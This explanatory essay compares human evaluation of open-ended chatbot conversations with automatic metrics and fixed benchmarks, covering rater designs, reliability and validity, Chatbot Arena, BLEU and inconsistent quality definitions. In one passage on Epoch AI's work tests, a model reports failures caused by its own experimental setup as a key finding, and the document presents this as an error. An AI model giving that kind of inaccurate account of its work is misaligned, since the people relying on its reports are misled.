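# Human evaluation of open-ended chat quality and its role alongside automated benchmarks

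## What it means to evaluate a chatbot by hand

Human evaluation of a chatbot means asking people to judge what it writes. Researchers and companies rely on it mostly for open-ended chat, where a user wants advice, ideas, company or a piece of writing and nobody can list the correct answers in advance. Much of AI testing does have such a list. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so a computer can put ten thousand multiple-choice questions to a model and count the right answers. For open-ended chat, somebody must first read the replies and decide whether they are coherent, relevant to the request and imaginative.

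In human evaluation, people called raters judge the quality of a chatbot's conversations. Some raters chat with the bot themselves, and others read the conversation afterwards. Each message by one party is a turn, and all the turns together make a dialogue. A rater can give a turn or a dialogue a Likert rating, which is a score on a short fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. Or the rater can make a pairwise comparison by choosing the better of two replies or dialogues, sometimes with the option of a tie. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers also use automatic metrics, which are formulas that score text, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare replies.

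### Why there is no answer key

Formulas that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer do badly on chat. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau et al., 2020) explains why with the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers, most of which share almost no words. Software with a specific task is easier to test. If a user asks a program to book a train ticket, a tester can check whether the ticket was booked.

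Open-ended requests make up a large share of what people type to chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a later OpenAI model to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. The model classified 26,070 as having several valid answers and only 8,817 as not. Because a model did the sorting, the exact split deserves little weight, but open-ended queries would still outnumber the rest even if many were misclassified. They also collected 25 separate human judgements on each example in a smaller set, and the raters often disagreed when asked which of two replies was better.

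Raters can disagree without anyone being careless. In *GrowLoop* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating conversation, a fixed panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of the replies it rated. A rater who cares about emotional support may find a brief reply cold, while one who cares about personal boundaries may find it suitably restrained. *GrowLoop* therefore treats choosing one correct verdict for such replies as arbitrary, and requires only that an automatic evaluator's verdict fall within the range of reasonable human opinion.

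The quality of a reply also depends on what came before it. Roller and colleagues point out that a rater who sees one turn at a time cannot catch a chatbot that keeps repeating itself, a habit people strongly dislike. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes five health-coaching chatbots built at Google, two of which asked many questions before recommending anything. Probing questions are often good coaching, and some users liked them, so any single turn might have looked fine. But 58% of the conversations with one of these chatbots and 71% with the other came to a forced end rather than a natural one, compared with 16% to 19% for the two that mixed questions with timely suggestions. One user complained of having to drag the conversation back to its original topic.

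### Two replies to the same request

Suppose a woman is telling a chatbot about her upcoming move to a small town. She mentions early on that she is vegetarian. Several turns later, she asks for a plan for her first weekend there and a funny opening line for meeting her neighbour.

Reply A is long and neatly formatted, with a heading and a bulleted list for each day. It suggests the local steakhouse for Saturday night and, for the neighbour, the old line about borrowing a cup of sugar. Reply B is a few sentences long. It suggests a café with a good meatless menu, recommends the Saturday market, and offers a joke she hasn't heard before: "I'm your new neighbour. I'm told the last ones were lovely, so I've come to manage expectations." But it gives the market's opening time as eight o'clock, when the market actually opens at ten.

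Raters can see the layout of Reply A at a glance, but it probably matters less to the user's weekend than anything else in the two replies. The steakhouse looks like a good suggestion to anyone who skipped the earlier turn, and the opening time looks fine until someone checks it. Whether the joke is funny depends on the reader. A rater's verdict will therefore depend partly on how much of the dialogue they read, how long they spend on it and whether they look anything up, and the design of the evaluation determines much of that.

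### Reliability and validity

A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale three times, and it reads 72 each time. A second scale reads 66, 73 and 71. The first scale is reliable because its readings agree, but it isn't valid because it doesn't show the person's actual weight. The second scale is unreliable, so any single reading from it is of little use, although the three readings happen to average exactly 70.

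A scale that is consistently off has a systematic error, while one whose readings jump around has a random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction from measurement theory to the study of LLM judges. Averaging more readings reduces random error but not systematic error, and the same is true of raters' scores. Scores are reliable to the extent that repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree, and valid to the extent that they measure the quality they are meant to measure.

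*SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that combine people and AI, covers three kinds of reliability: whether results stay the same over time, whether different versions of the evaluation give the same results, and whether the parts of one evaluation measure the same concept. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

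Raters can agree with one another without measuring quality. If ten hurried raters compared two weekend plans and all rewarded tidy formatting, they would all choose the tidier plan, and their perfect agreement would reflect only the formatting. If a developer then tuned the chatbot to please those raters, its score would rise but its weekend plans would not improve. This is overfitting, which means improving a score by fitting the particular test or its raters without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

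The "necessary" half of the rule assumes that there is one true value to find, so it needs more care with chat than with body weight. If ten raters split five to five over the joke, each may be reporting their own taste quite accurately. The split makes it hard to give the joke a single score for how funny it is, but it is much less of a problem when the goal is to estimate how many people would laugh.

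*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a case in which more consistent scores were not more valid. Language models read conversations and scored the participants' symptoms of depression. The scores for separate symptoms were highly consistent with each other, with a median of 0.91 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency on which 1 is the usual maximum. But across combinations of model and prompt, this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the scores identified depressed participants. A model could form one overall impression of a person, right or wrong, and score every symptom to match. Agreement between differently worded versions of the same prompt was a much better guide to validity, with a correlation of 0.71. So it matters which kind of consistency an evaluation reports, and internal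 consistency, which any long questionnaire easily produces, may be the least informative kind.

### Three ways to collect the judgements

In one common design, the rater chats with the chatbot for a while and then scores it. Srinivas and colleagues used this design with 31 participants and five coaching chatbots. Each participant spent an hour and a half with the chatbots, chose topics of personal interest from a list of 33 scenarios, answered 19 questions about each chatbot on a 1-to-5 scale, and ranked all five at the end. The study collected 155 dialogues over 50 person-hours of feedback.

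Users who rate their own chats have the great advantage of knowing what they wanted. The woman in the example would spot the steakhouse at once. She would be less able to judge the market's opening time, because she would fill in the form before Saturday morning, when she would find out. Many such studies also ask people to play a role, which can weaken the advantage, since a meat-eater pretending to be vegetarian could easily overlook the steakhouse. In one collection of 1,920 dialogues, participants received an emotion and a situation to role-play before they chatted with the program and scored it.

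Other studies give finished transcripts to outside raters, which is cheaper and lets several people judge the same dialogue. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) recruited 124 people online to read 200 dialogues about choosing a film. Each person spent about 23 minutes on ten dialogues, answering 18 questions about each one as if they were the person seeking a recommendation.

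Müller and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the dialogues themselves rather than from the raters' strictness or noise. For a single rater, the share was 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised those figures to 0.69 and 0.41. Many of the 18 answers were also correlated, as if the raters had formed one general opinion of each dialogue and filled in much of the form from it. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and the depression study found something very similar in language models. Both speakers in these film dialogues were human, so the study tests the method of reading transcripts, not any chatbot.

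In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) tested whether outside readers can recover what the user felt, paying new raters to read and score those 1,920 role-played dialogues. For individual dialogues, the readers' scores correlated only weakly with the users' own, at 0.32, partly because only one user had scored each dialogue, which made the scores noisy. When scores were averaged over each chatbot's dialogues, the correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.61, too uncertain to count as evidence, when only the order of the scores was compared. The study covered just four chatbots, all from around 2020, and large differences between them would be hard for any reader to miss. Still, outside readers seem far better at telling a poor chatbot from a good one than at judging how a particular conversation went for the user.

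Expertise may help somewhat. Srinivas and colleagues had three professional health coaches score the 155 transcripts, then averaged their scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between coaches and users was 0.52 for the chatbot's usability and 0.48 for goal-setting, but only 0.25 for questions about motivation, which depend most on the user's inner state.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had already separated the first-person view from the third-party one. They also distinguished quality from preference, since a reader can think a story is good and still not like it. An outside rater can say that Reply B's joke is well made, but only the woman can say whether she would dare to use it. Lee and colleagues recorded 1,015 sessions of people working with four models of the GPT-3 era, and found that even the model that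 did worst on tests without a live user could match or outperform the others when people worked with it.

Public voting is the newest way to evaluate chatbots by hand. In the second half of the 2010s, chatbot researchers typically recruited raters for each study and had them either choose between two possible next turns or chat for a few minutes and give a Likert rating. In April 2023 a research group that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anybody could compare models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The site moved to its own address in September 2024 under the name LMArena. In January 2026 the company shortened the name to Arena, saying the platform had outgrown the "LM", for language model. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation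 and leaderboards* gives the company's June 2026 count as 82 million votes.

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site shows replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena excludes those votes from the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. Arena turns the anonymous votes into a public leaderboard using a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that estimates one strength score per chatbot from pairwise wins and losses. Chiang and colleagues had visitors compare replies rather than score them because they saw no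 way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard.

Arena voters are real users with real requests, unlike role-players and transcript readers. But their conversations are short, averaging 1.3 rounds of prompt and reply in the data up to January 2024, so most votes didn't test whether a model remembered anything from an earlier turn. To test that, the woman planning her weekend would have to mention her diet and then ask for the plan in the same conversation before voting. If she voted in between, two newly drawn models would answer her next message, and the *FAQ* warns that earlier context may not carry over when the models change. If it didn't, suggesting a steakhouse would not be a memory failure, because the new models would never have received the information about her diet.

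## What automatic metrics and fixed benchmarks miss

Automatic metrics that compare a chatbot's reply with a reference answer are poor measures of chat quality. Benchmarks of questions with known answers work much better, but they cover only part of what makes a reply good, and a developer can raise a benchmark score without improving the chatbot.

### Scoring the weekend plan by word overlap

The best-known formula is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). It compares a text with a reference, which is an answer that a person wrote in advance. The more words and phrases the text shares with the reference, the higher its score.

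Suppose a researcher uses BLEU on one line from each of the two weekend plans for the vegetarian who is moving to a small town:

- Reference: "On Saturday you could have dinner at the vegetarian café."
- Reply A: "On Saturday you could have dinner at the local steakhouse."
- Reply B: "The café by the river has a good meatless menu."

Each line has ten words. The program first counts how many of a reply's words also appear in the reference. Reply A scores eight out of ten because only "local" and "steakhouse" are missing from the reference. Reply B scores two, for "café" and "the". It contains "the" twice, but BLEU doesn't count the second because the reference has only one. Without that rule, a reply that repeated "the" ten times would score ten out of ten.

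The program then does the same for every run of two, three and four consecutive words.

| Matches with the reference | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Runs of two words | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Runs of three words | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs of four words | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU score | 0.76 | 0 |

*BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula that combines these counts:

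BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to p₄. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference. Both replies are as long as the reference, so BP is 1. For Reply A, the four shares multiply to one third, and the fourth root of one third is about 0.76. For Reply B, three of the shares are zero, so the product is zero.

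The best possible BLEU score is 1, so the reply that suggests a steakhouse to a vegetarian scores very well, while Reply B, which she could use, scores 0. Many versions of BLEU replace the zeros with tiny numbers, but Reply B would still score much lower.

BLEU makes more sense for translation, because the original sentence limits what a good translation can say, while nothing similar limits a weekend plan. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to work with several references, and a second reference that praised a "good meatless menu" would have helped Reply B. But the researcher would also need references for the market, a quiet night in, and endless other good plans.

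### How the formulas compared with people

Chatbot researchers used BLEU anyway, and by the mid-2010s it was a common way to report progress. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether BLEU agreed with human judgement. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: one written for it by a person, three generated or selected by chatbots of the time, and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how reasonable each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the rest.

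On the Twitter conversations, the standard version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, where 1 means the two rankings of the replies are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A version that counted only single words and pairs did slightly better, at 0.36. On the Ubuntu conversations, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.04, low enough to be chance. None of the nine metrics Liu and colleagues tried had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on the Ubuntu data.

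When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' scores had a correlation of about 0.95 on both sets of conversations. That correlation overstates how well individual volunteers agreed, because averaging over 11 or 12 people removes much of the noise. But it means noisy ratings can't explain why BLEU did so badly. The test was also fairly easy, since one reply in five had nothing to do with the conversation.

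Even BLEU's modest success on Twitter came partly from trivial features. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, the word-pair version's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies much longer or shorter than the reference also had a lower average single-word BLEU score than the others (0.10 compared with 0.17), although the volunteers rated both groups about the same.

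Some of the other metrics used embeddings to compare the meanings of words rather than the words themselves. Embeddings are lists of numbers that programs assign to words so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. This helped less than one might expect. In one Twitter conversation, a user who had never felt sadder asked whether the other person really wanted to hear the story. The volunteers gave the reply "i'm just so happy for you" a low score, but these metrics gave it a high one, probably because "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome", which was in the reference.

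These metrics also gave very precise results. On the Ubuntu data, one program scored 0.650 on one of the metrics and a simpler program scored 0.536, each with a margin of error of about 0.003. A researcher could easily have announced a clear winner. Yet the metric's correlation with human ratings on that data was −0.14, so its scores were consistent but not a valid measure of quality.

The study is old and small, and today's chatbots write far better than the programs it tested, but a good reply can still share almost no words with the reference. Liu and colleagues suggested training a program on human scores so that it could rate replies in context, and LLM judges now do something similar without a reference.

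### What fixed questions measure well

Benchmarks avoid the problem of many good answers by using questions with only one correct answer. If the question is when the town's Saturday market opens and the correct answer is "ten o'clock", Reply B would lose the point for saying "eight o'clock", however well it was phrased. A human rater who didn't look up the opening time might have given Reply B full marks, so a benchmark can easily be more accurate than a human rater on matters of fact.

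Fixed questions are good for testing knowledge and reasoning that ends in a checkable result, such as a sum or a working program. A laboratory can also give next year's model the same questions and mark them by the same rule, whereas human raters may change from year to year, and even the same people may judge differently. Once the questions are written, running them costs little.

Writing good questions can be expensive. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from a research group that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham describes the work behind GPQA, a set of very hard science questions from late 2023. Experts wrote the questions and tried each other's, so the makers knew, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions difficult. Most benchmarks now last only months before models saturate them, meaning that the models score too high for the benchmark to tell them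 apart. Burnham thinks GPQA lasted about two years.

Burnham also argues that a model with a high GPQA score really is good at questions like those in GPQA. That seems right, and it is useful to know. But it is a mistake to take the score as evidence that the model could do a scientist's job, or discuss science well with a nervous teenager.

All this assumes that the benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had reviewed another batch of benchmarks. It passed one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

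Fixed benchmarks could test some of what they usually leave out, such as memory. A test writer could mention the woman's vegetarian diet in the first turn, ask for a restaurant five turns later, and mark any steakhouse wrong. Many benchmarks leave this out because each item is a single question with a single answer.

Tone is much harder to check. No answer key can show whether the joke about the last neighbours would charm this neighbour, or whether the woman would dare to tell it. Nor can it show how well a plan fits the person. She might be exhausted from packing and want two ideas rather than a schedule, while a different user might want every hour filled. A test writer could require replies to be "friendly" or "the right length", but somebody would then have to judge whether each reply was.

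### How a benchmark score can rise on its own

Even for what it covers, a benchmark is useful only while a high score reflects ability. Developers can overfit to a benchmark, as they can to human votes, and may do so without meaning to.

The simplest way a benchmark score can mislead is through contamination, when test questions get into the training data. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may memorize the answers. A model that had seen the question about the Saturday market would correctly answer "ten o'clock" but might still be unable to work out when the bakery opens.

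A developer can also overfit without training the model on any test questions, by using the test to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a chatbot, and each would get 80% of such questions right in the long run. On a benchmark of 500 questions, luck alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If each version's luck is independent of the others', the best of the 20 will typically score a little over 83%. The team releases that version and reports 83%, but it is no better than the other 19 and will score about 80% on new questions. Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the effect is usually smaller. The usual remedy is to choose with one set of questions and report the score on another.

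Training on look-alike questions is harder to classify. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of word problems about shopping can write a hundred thousand more, or have a model write them. None is a copy of a test question, and training on them may make the model better at such problems. But people usually read the score as a sign of general mathematical ability, which may have hardly changed.

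One way to check for overfitting is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems built to match GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school math word problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that overfitting had partly inflated their GSM8k scores. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. A public benchmark score can therefore be badly inflated for one model and about right for another, and readers can't tell which scores are inflated from the published results alone.

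More recent claims about overfitting often lack this kind of measurement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train AIs to the benchmark, but they give no figures. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes a similar guess by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had noticed that AI agents did better on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, than on METR's own tasks. It suggested that companies might already be training on tasks like MirrorCode's. It also pointed out that MirrorCode tells the model exactly what the finished program must do, which makes the work easier to check along the way. Either or both of these could explain the difference, and results on programming tasks are weak evidence about chat.

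Benchmark makers now take precautions against models memorising test questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test published in November 2026, researchers used AI mistakes that people had shared on social media only to plan the test, then wrote new questions. They have published only about a fifth of these, so the rest should be harder to train on. Developers can still study the published questions and write similar ones.

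### Level on benchmarks, far apart when graded by hand

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee and scored each model by the share of those expectations its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

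The October leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues describe some of their mistakes, including two that a multiple-choice test would not have caught. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a chart that an Epoch designer kept simple, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

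Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two models in the title roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. But when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

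The comparison used work tasks, not chat, and the graders checked for specific requirements. They didn't say which model they would rather talk to, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Fable 5.2 in conversation. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, one odd result could have moved an average by several points, though probably not by 17. The comparison does show that models can tie on a large collection of benchmarks and still differ greatly on work that takes judgement.

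A gap between two models' average scores doesn't show why they differ. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that the models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on open-ended ones. The two models could be equally good at clearly defined tasks but quite different at open-ended ones, or one could have had more practice on benchmark-like questions.

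### Right most of the time

The way a benchmark is scored can also mislead. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models fail at things people find easy. It has 544 simple questions, some of them about pictures. One is to count the mugs of coffee in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that a model can't do well by getting one version right and the next wrong.

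The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they succeeded at least once in every group of close variants. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Other models fell much further, including one that solved at least 98.5% of the groups some of the time but only 18.6% consistently.

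Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The stricter score counts the same mistakes in a way that matters more to somebody who relies on the model every day.

The figures also shouldn't be read as error rates for ordinary chat. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test overrepresents known weak spots. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, but it plays no part in most text conversations. Each item is a single turn, so the test can't detect when a chatbot forgets a diet the user mentioned earlier in the conversation.

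Still, Kelly and colleagues found this gap with a better automated test, not with human raters. The questions have definite answers, so repeating them and varying the wording was enough to reveal it. Raters might well have missed it, because someone who saw one answer from one of the top models would have found it correct about 97% of the time and had no reason to ask again.

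## How coherence and relevance are defined for raters

Raters who are asked only whether a reply is "coherent" or "relevant" each have to decide what the word means. Careful researchers turn both words into questions that raters can answer from the dialogue.

Raters usually judge relevance by whether the reply addresses what the user just said. If someone asks for a weekend plan and the chatbot describes the town's history, the reply isn't relevant, even if it is accurate and well written.

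A coherent reply makes sense, agrees with itself and with earlier turns, and doesn't repeat what the chatbot has already said. Some failures are visible within a single reply, such as "I like pizza, but I don't like it", an example from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Others are visible only to a rater who also sees the earlier turns. In an example from *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024), a speaker who is flying to London for the first time later mentions having been there before.

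Both replies to the woman moving to a small town are relevant because each provides the weekend plan and funny opening line she asked for. Each also makes sense on its own, but they differ in how consistent they are with the earlier dialogue. Reply A suggests a steakhouse, although the woman has said she is vegetarian.

Whether that makes Reply A incoherent depends on the wording of the question. A rater who checks only whether the chatbot contradicts itself could pass the steakhouse, because the chatbot never said anything about her diet, but one who checks whether the reply fits everything the user has said would fail it. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, lists "inference memory" and "self-coherence" as separate abilities in MultiChallenge, a benchmark for longer conversations, and the steakhouse presumably belongs under memory. Reply B's mistake about the market's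 opening time is factual, so it counts against coherence only if the definition includes accuracy.

### Sensible and specific: Google's Meena

One widely known definition, "sensibleness," combines accuracy with relevance and coherence in one label. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google used it in their January 2020 paper on Meena, a chatbot trained on social media conversations. They asked raters up to two yes-or-no questions about each of Meena's replies. The first, for sensibleness, was whether the reply made sense in context, and raters had to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

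If the reply made sense, the rater then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense, but it would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about not getting enough of Roger Federer is specific. Any reply that didn't make sense automatically counted as not specific.

The researchers added specificity because a chatbot can avoid talking nonsense by saying almost nothing. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that was plainly the better conversationalist. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. The final score is the plain average of the two percentages:

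Score = (% sensible + % specific) ÷ 2

GenericBot therefore scored (70 + 0) ÷ 2 = 35%, and DialoGPT about 51%.

Those figures come from a test in which each chatbot replied to 1,477 fixed openings of one to three turns. The researchers also collected free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, usually about 100 per chatbot. The full version of Meena scored 79% in these conversations. The table gives the results for people talking to each other and for four other chatbots.

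| Free conversation | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

The scores are not fully comparable because the procedure varied. Paid raters chatted with Meena, Cleverbot and DialoGPT and labelled the replies themselves. Company volunteers held the conversations with Mitsuku, XiaoIce and other people, and outside raters labelled the replies. The choice of questions may also have lowered the scores of XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot. Its makers designed it for empathy and long-term engagement, and volunteers noticed its empathy and personality, but neither question measured these qualities.

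Chatbots with the same average can also have different strengths. Mitsuku and Cleverbot tied, although Mitsuku made sense more often and Cleverbot was more specific. People lost most of their marks for vague replies, which are common in small talk, so a chatbot could beat the human score of 86% while making sense less often than a person does.

Repetition was mainly a problem in the longer conversations. In about a third of its longer conversations, an earlier version of Meena partly repeated itself towards the end. In one, it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the user accused it of lying. The researchers added a rule that removed candidate replies sharing long stretches of text with earlier turns, and the score rose from 74% to 79%. The fixed openings had three turns at most, so the chatbot had little chance to repeat itself when replying to them.

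Meena's questions would produce odd scores for the two weekend plans. A rater who missed the diet and didn't check the market's hours would mark both replies sensible and specific. One who noticed the diet would give Reply A no marks. A very diligent rater who also looked up the opening time would give Reply B no marks either, because a factual error makes a reply "not sensible" and therefore not specific. The replies would again score the same, although arriving early at a market is a much smaller problem than sending a vegetarian to a steakhouse for the evening.

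### One name, many qualities

Google published the questions its raters answered, but many researchers have not. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers that used people to judge computer-generated text. The papers appeared between 2000 and 2019 at the main specialist conferences on the subject, and only a minority were about dialogue. They contained 478 evaluations, each of one quality. Of these, 279 didn't define the quality, 311 didn't report the question raters answered, and 98 didn't name the quality being measured.

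The papers used 204 different names for qualities, but when the researchers grouped them by what each evaluation seemed to have measured, they found only 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" ten and "coherence" eight. Depending on the paper, "coherence" could mean that the content was in a good order, that it suited the context, or that the text was fluent and grammatical. Conversely, "accuracy", "correctness", "informativeness" and "clarity" could all mean that a text correctly conveyed the information it was based on.

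The figure of 71 is rough, because in trial runs the researchers agreed poorly on which quality an evaluation had measured. Their agreement was at best 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this disagreement tends to support their complaint, since even experts who had read the papers closely couldn't tell what many of them had measured.

The confusion makes it hard to compare studies. Suppose one study defines coherence as presenting information in a clear order, and its raters prefer Reply A, which has a heading and a list for each day. Another defines it as fitting what the user said earlier, and its raters prefer Reply B. A reader who sees only the word "coherence" would think the studies contradicted each other, when both could be right. Averaging their scores would be meaningless. An automatic metric tested against "coherence" ratings might also match them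 in one study and fail in the next only because the raters answered a different question.

Chatbot researchers have also used inconsistent evaluation criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found more than 27 criteria in use, and few papers used exactly the same set. Nearly half of the papers that claimed to measure fluency actually measured grammar or naturalness.

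More recent papers have not settled on a common vocabulary. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the criteria from papers published between 2020 and 2025, and found 7,418 different wordings. That number isn't comparable with the earlier 204, because it covers far more papers and counts "Coherence" and "coherence" as two wordings. In their sorted list of criteria for human raters, fluency appeared in 806 papers, relevance in 805 and coherence in 630. In dialogue papers, however, the use of fluency had fallen sharply, probably because almost every modern chatbot writes fluently.

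### Questions that no longer separate chatbots

Mendonça and colleagues argued in 2024 that raters should concentrate on coherence and common sense. They wrote that fluency and relevance scores were useful when chatbots often produced broken sentences or ignored the user, but that these scores can't show which chatbot is better once nearly all of them pass both tests.

To support this, three members of their laboratory rated 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT. The dialogues averaged four turns. The raters judged whether each was grammatical, free of contradictions, and consistent with basic facts about the world. None of them found any problems with fluency.

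That is good evidence against asking about fluency, at least in English. There is much less evidence on relevance, because the raters weren't asked about it. In the paper's one example, GPT-4 gave an older chatbot's reply 2 out of 5 for relevance and gave two newer chatbots' replies 5. GPT-3.5 also wrote both sides of the 100 dialogues, so there was no real user to misunderstand. Most of the dialogues passed on coherence and common sense, so those questions didn't do much to distinguish between dialogues either.

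The definition of common sense also needs careful wording. The instructions said that drinking coffee for refreshment in summer fails common sense, but people drink iced coffee for that reason.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025), a later project by the same three researchers, kept a label for irrelevance. It used language models to play users talking to eight open models in six languages. In one English dialogue, the user asked whether the chatbot had any recent data on religious trends. The chatbot, a small Qwen model, called the trend interesting and asked whether the user had seen any numbers. An LLM judge gave the dialogue 5 out of 5, but a human rater gave it 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered the question. That sounds like a failure of relevance, but the rater recorded it under coherence, so the confusion between the two terms persisted despite the irrelevance label.

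*MEDAL* also suggests that fluency still matters outside English. An LLM judge flagged many German replies from the Qwen models as uninterpretable, and the researchers checked some of them and found Chinese and English words mixed into the German. Dropping the fluency question seems safe for a strong model in English, but not for a small model in another language.

### When the request arrives in pieces

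*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on how well models keep track of a conversation. The researchers took 600 instructions based on existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one word problem, a boy named Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the other facts in later turns, at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user.

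The correct answer is five hours, because Jay needs 60 snowballs and gains 12 an hour (20 made minus 8 melted). A model that has been given the target and the 20 an hour, but not yet the melting rate, may answer three hours and then have to abandon that answer when the melting rate is added.

The 15 models' performance dropped by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm.

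Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score and inconsistency by the gap between that and its 10th-percentile score. Ability fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled. A rater who holds one conversation with a model may therefore see it close to its best or its worst.

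The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and rely too much on their earlier answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between, where a remark about being vegetarian could easily fall. Repeating all the information at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 93% when given the full instruction from the start.

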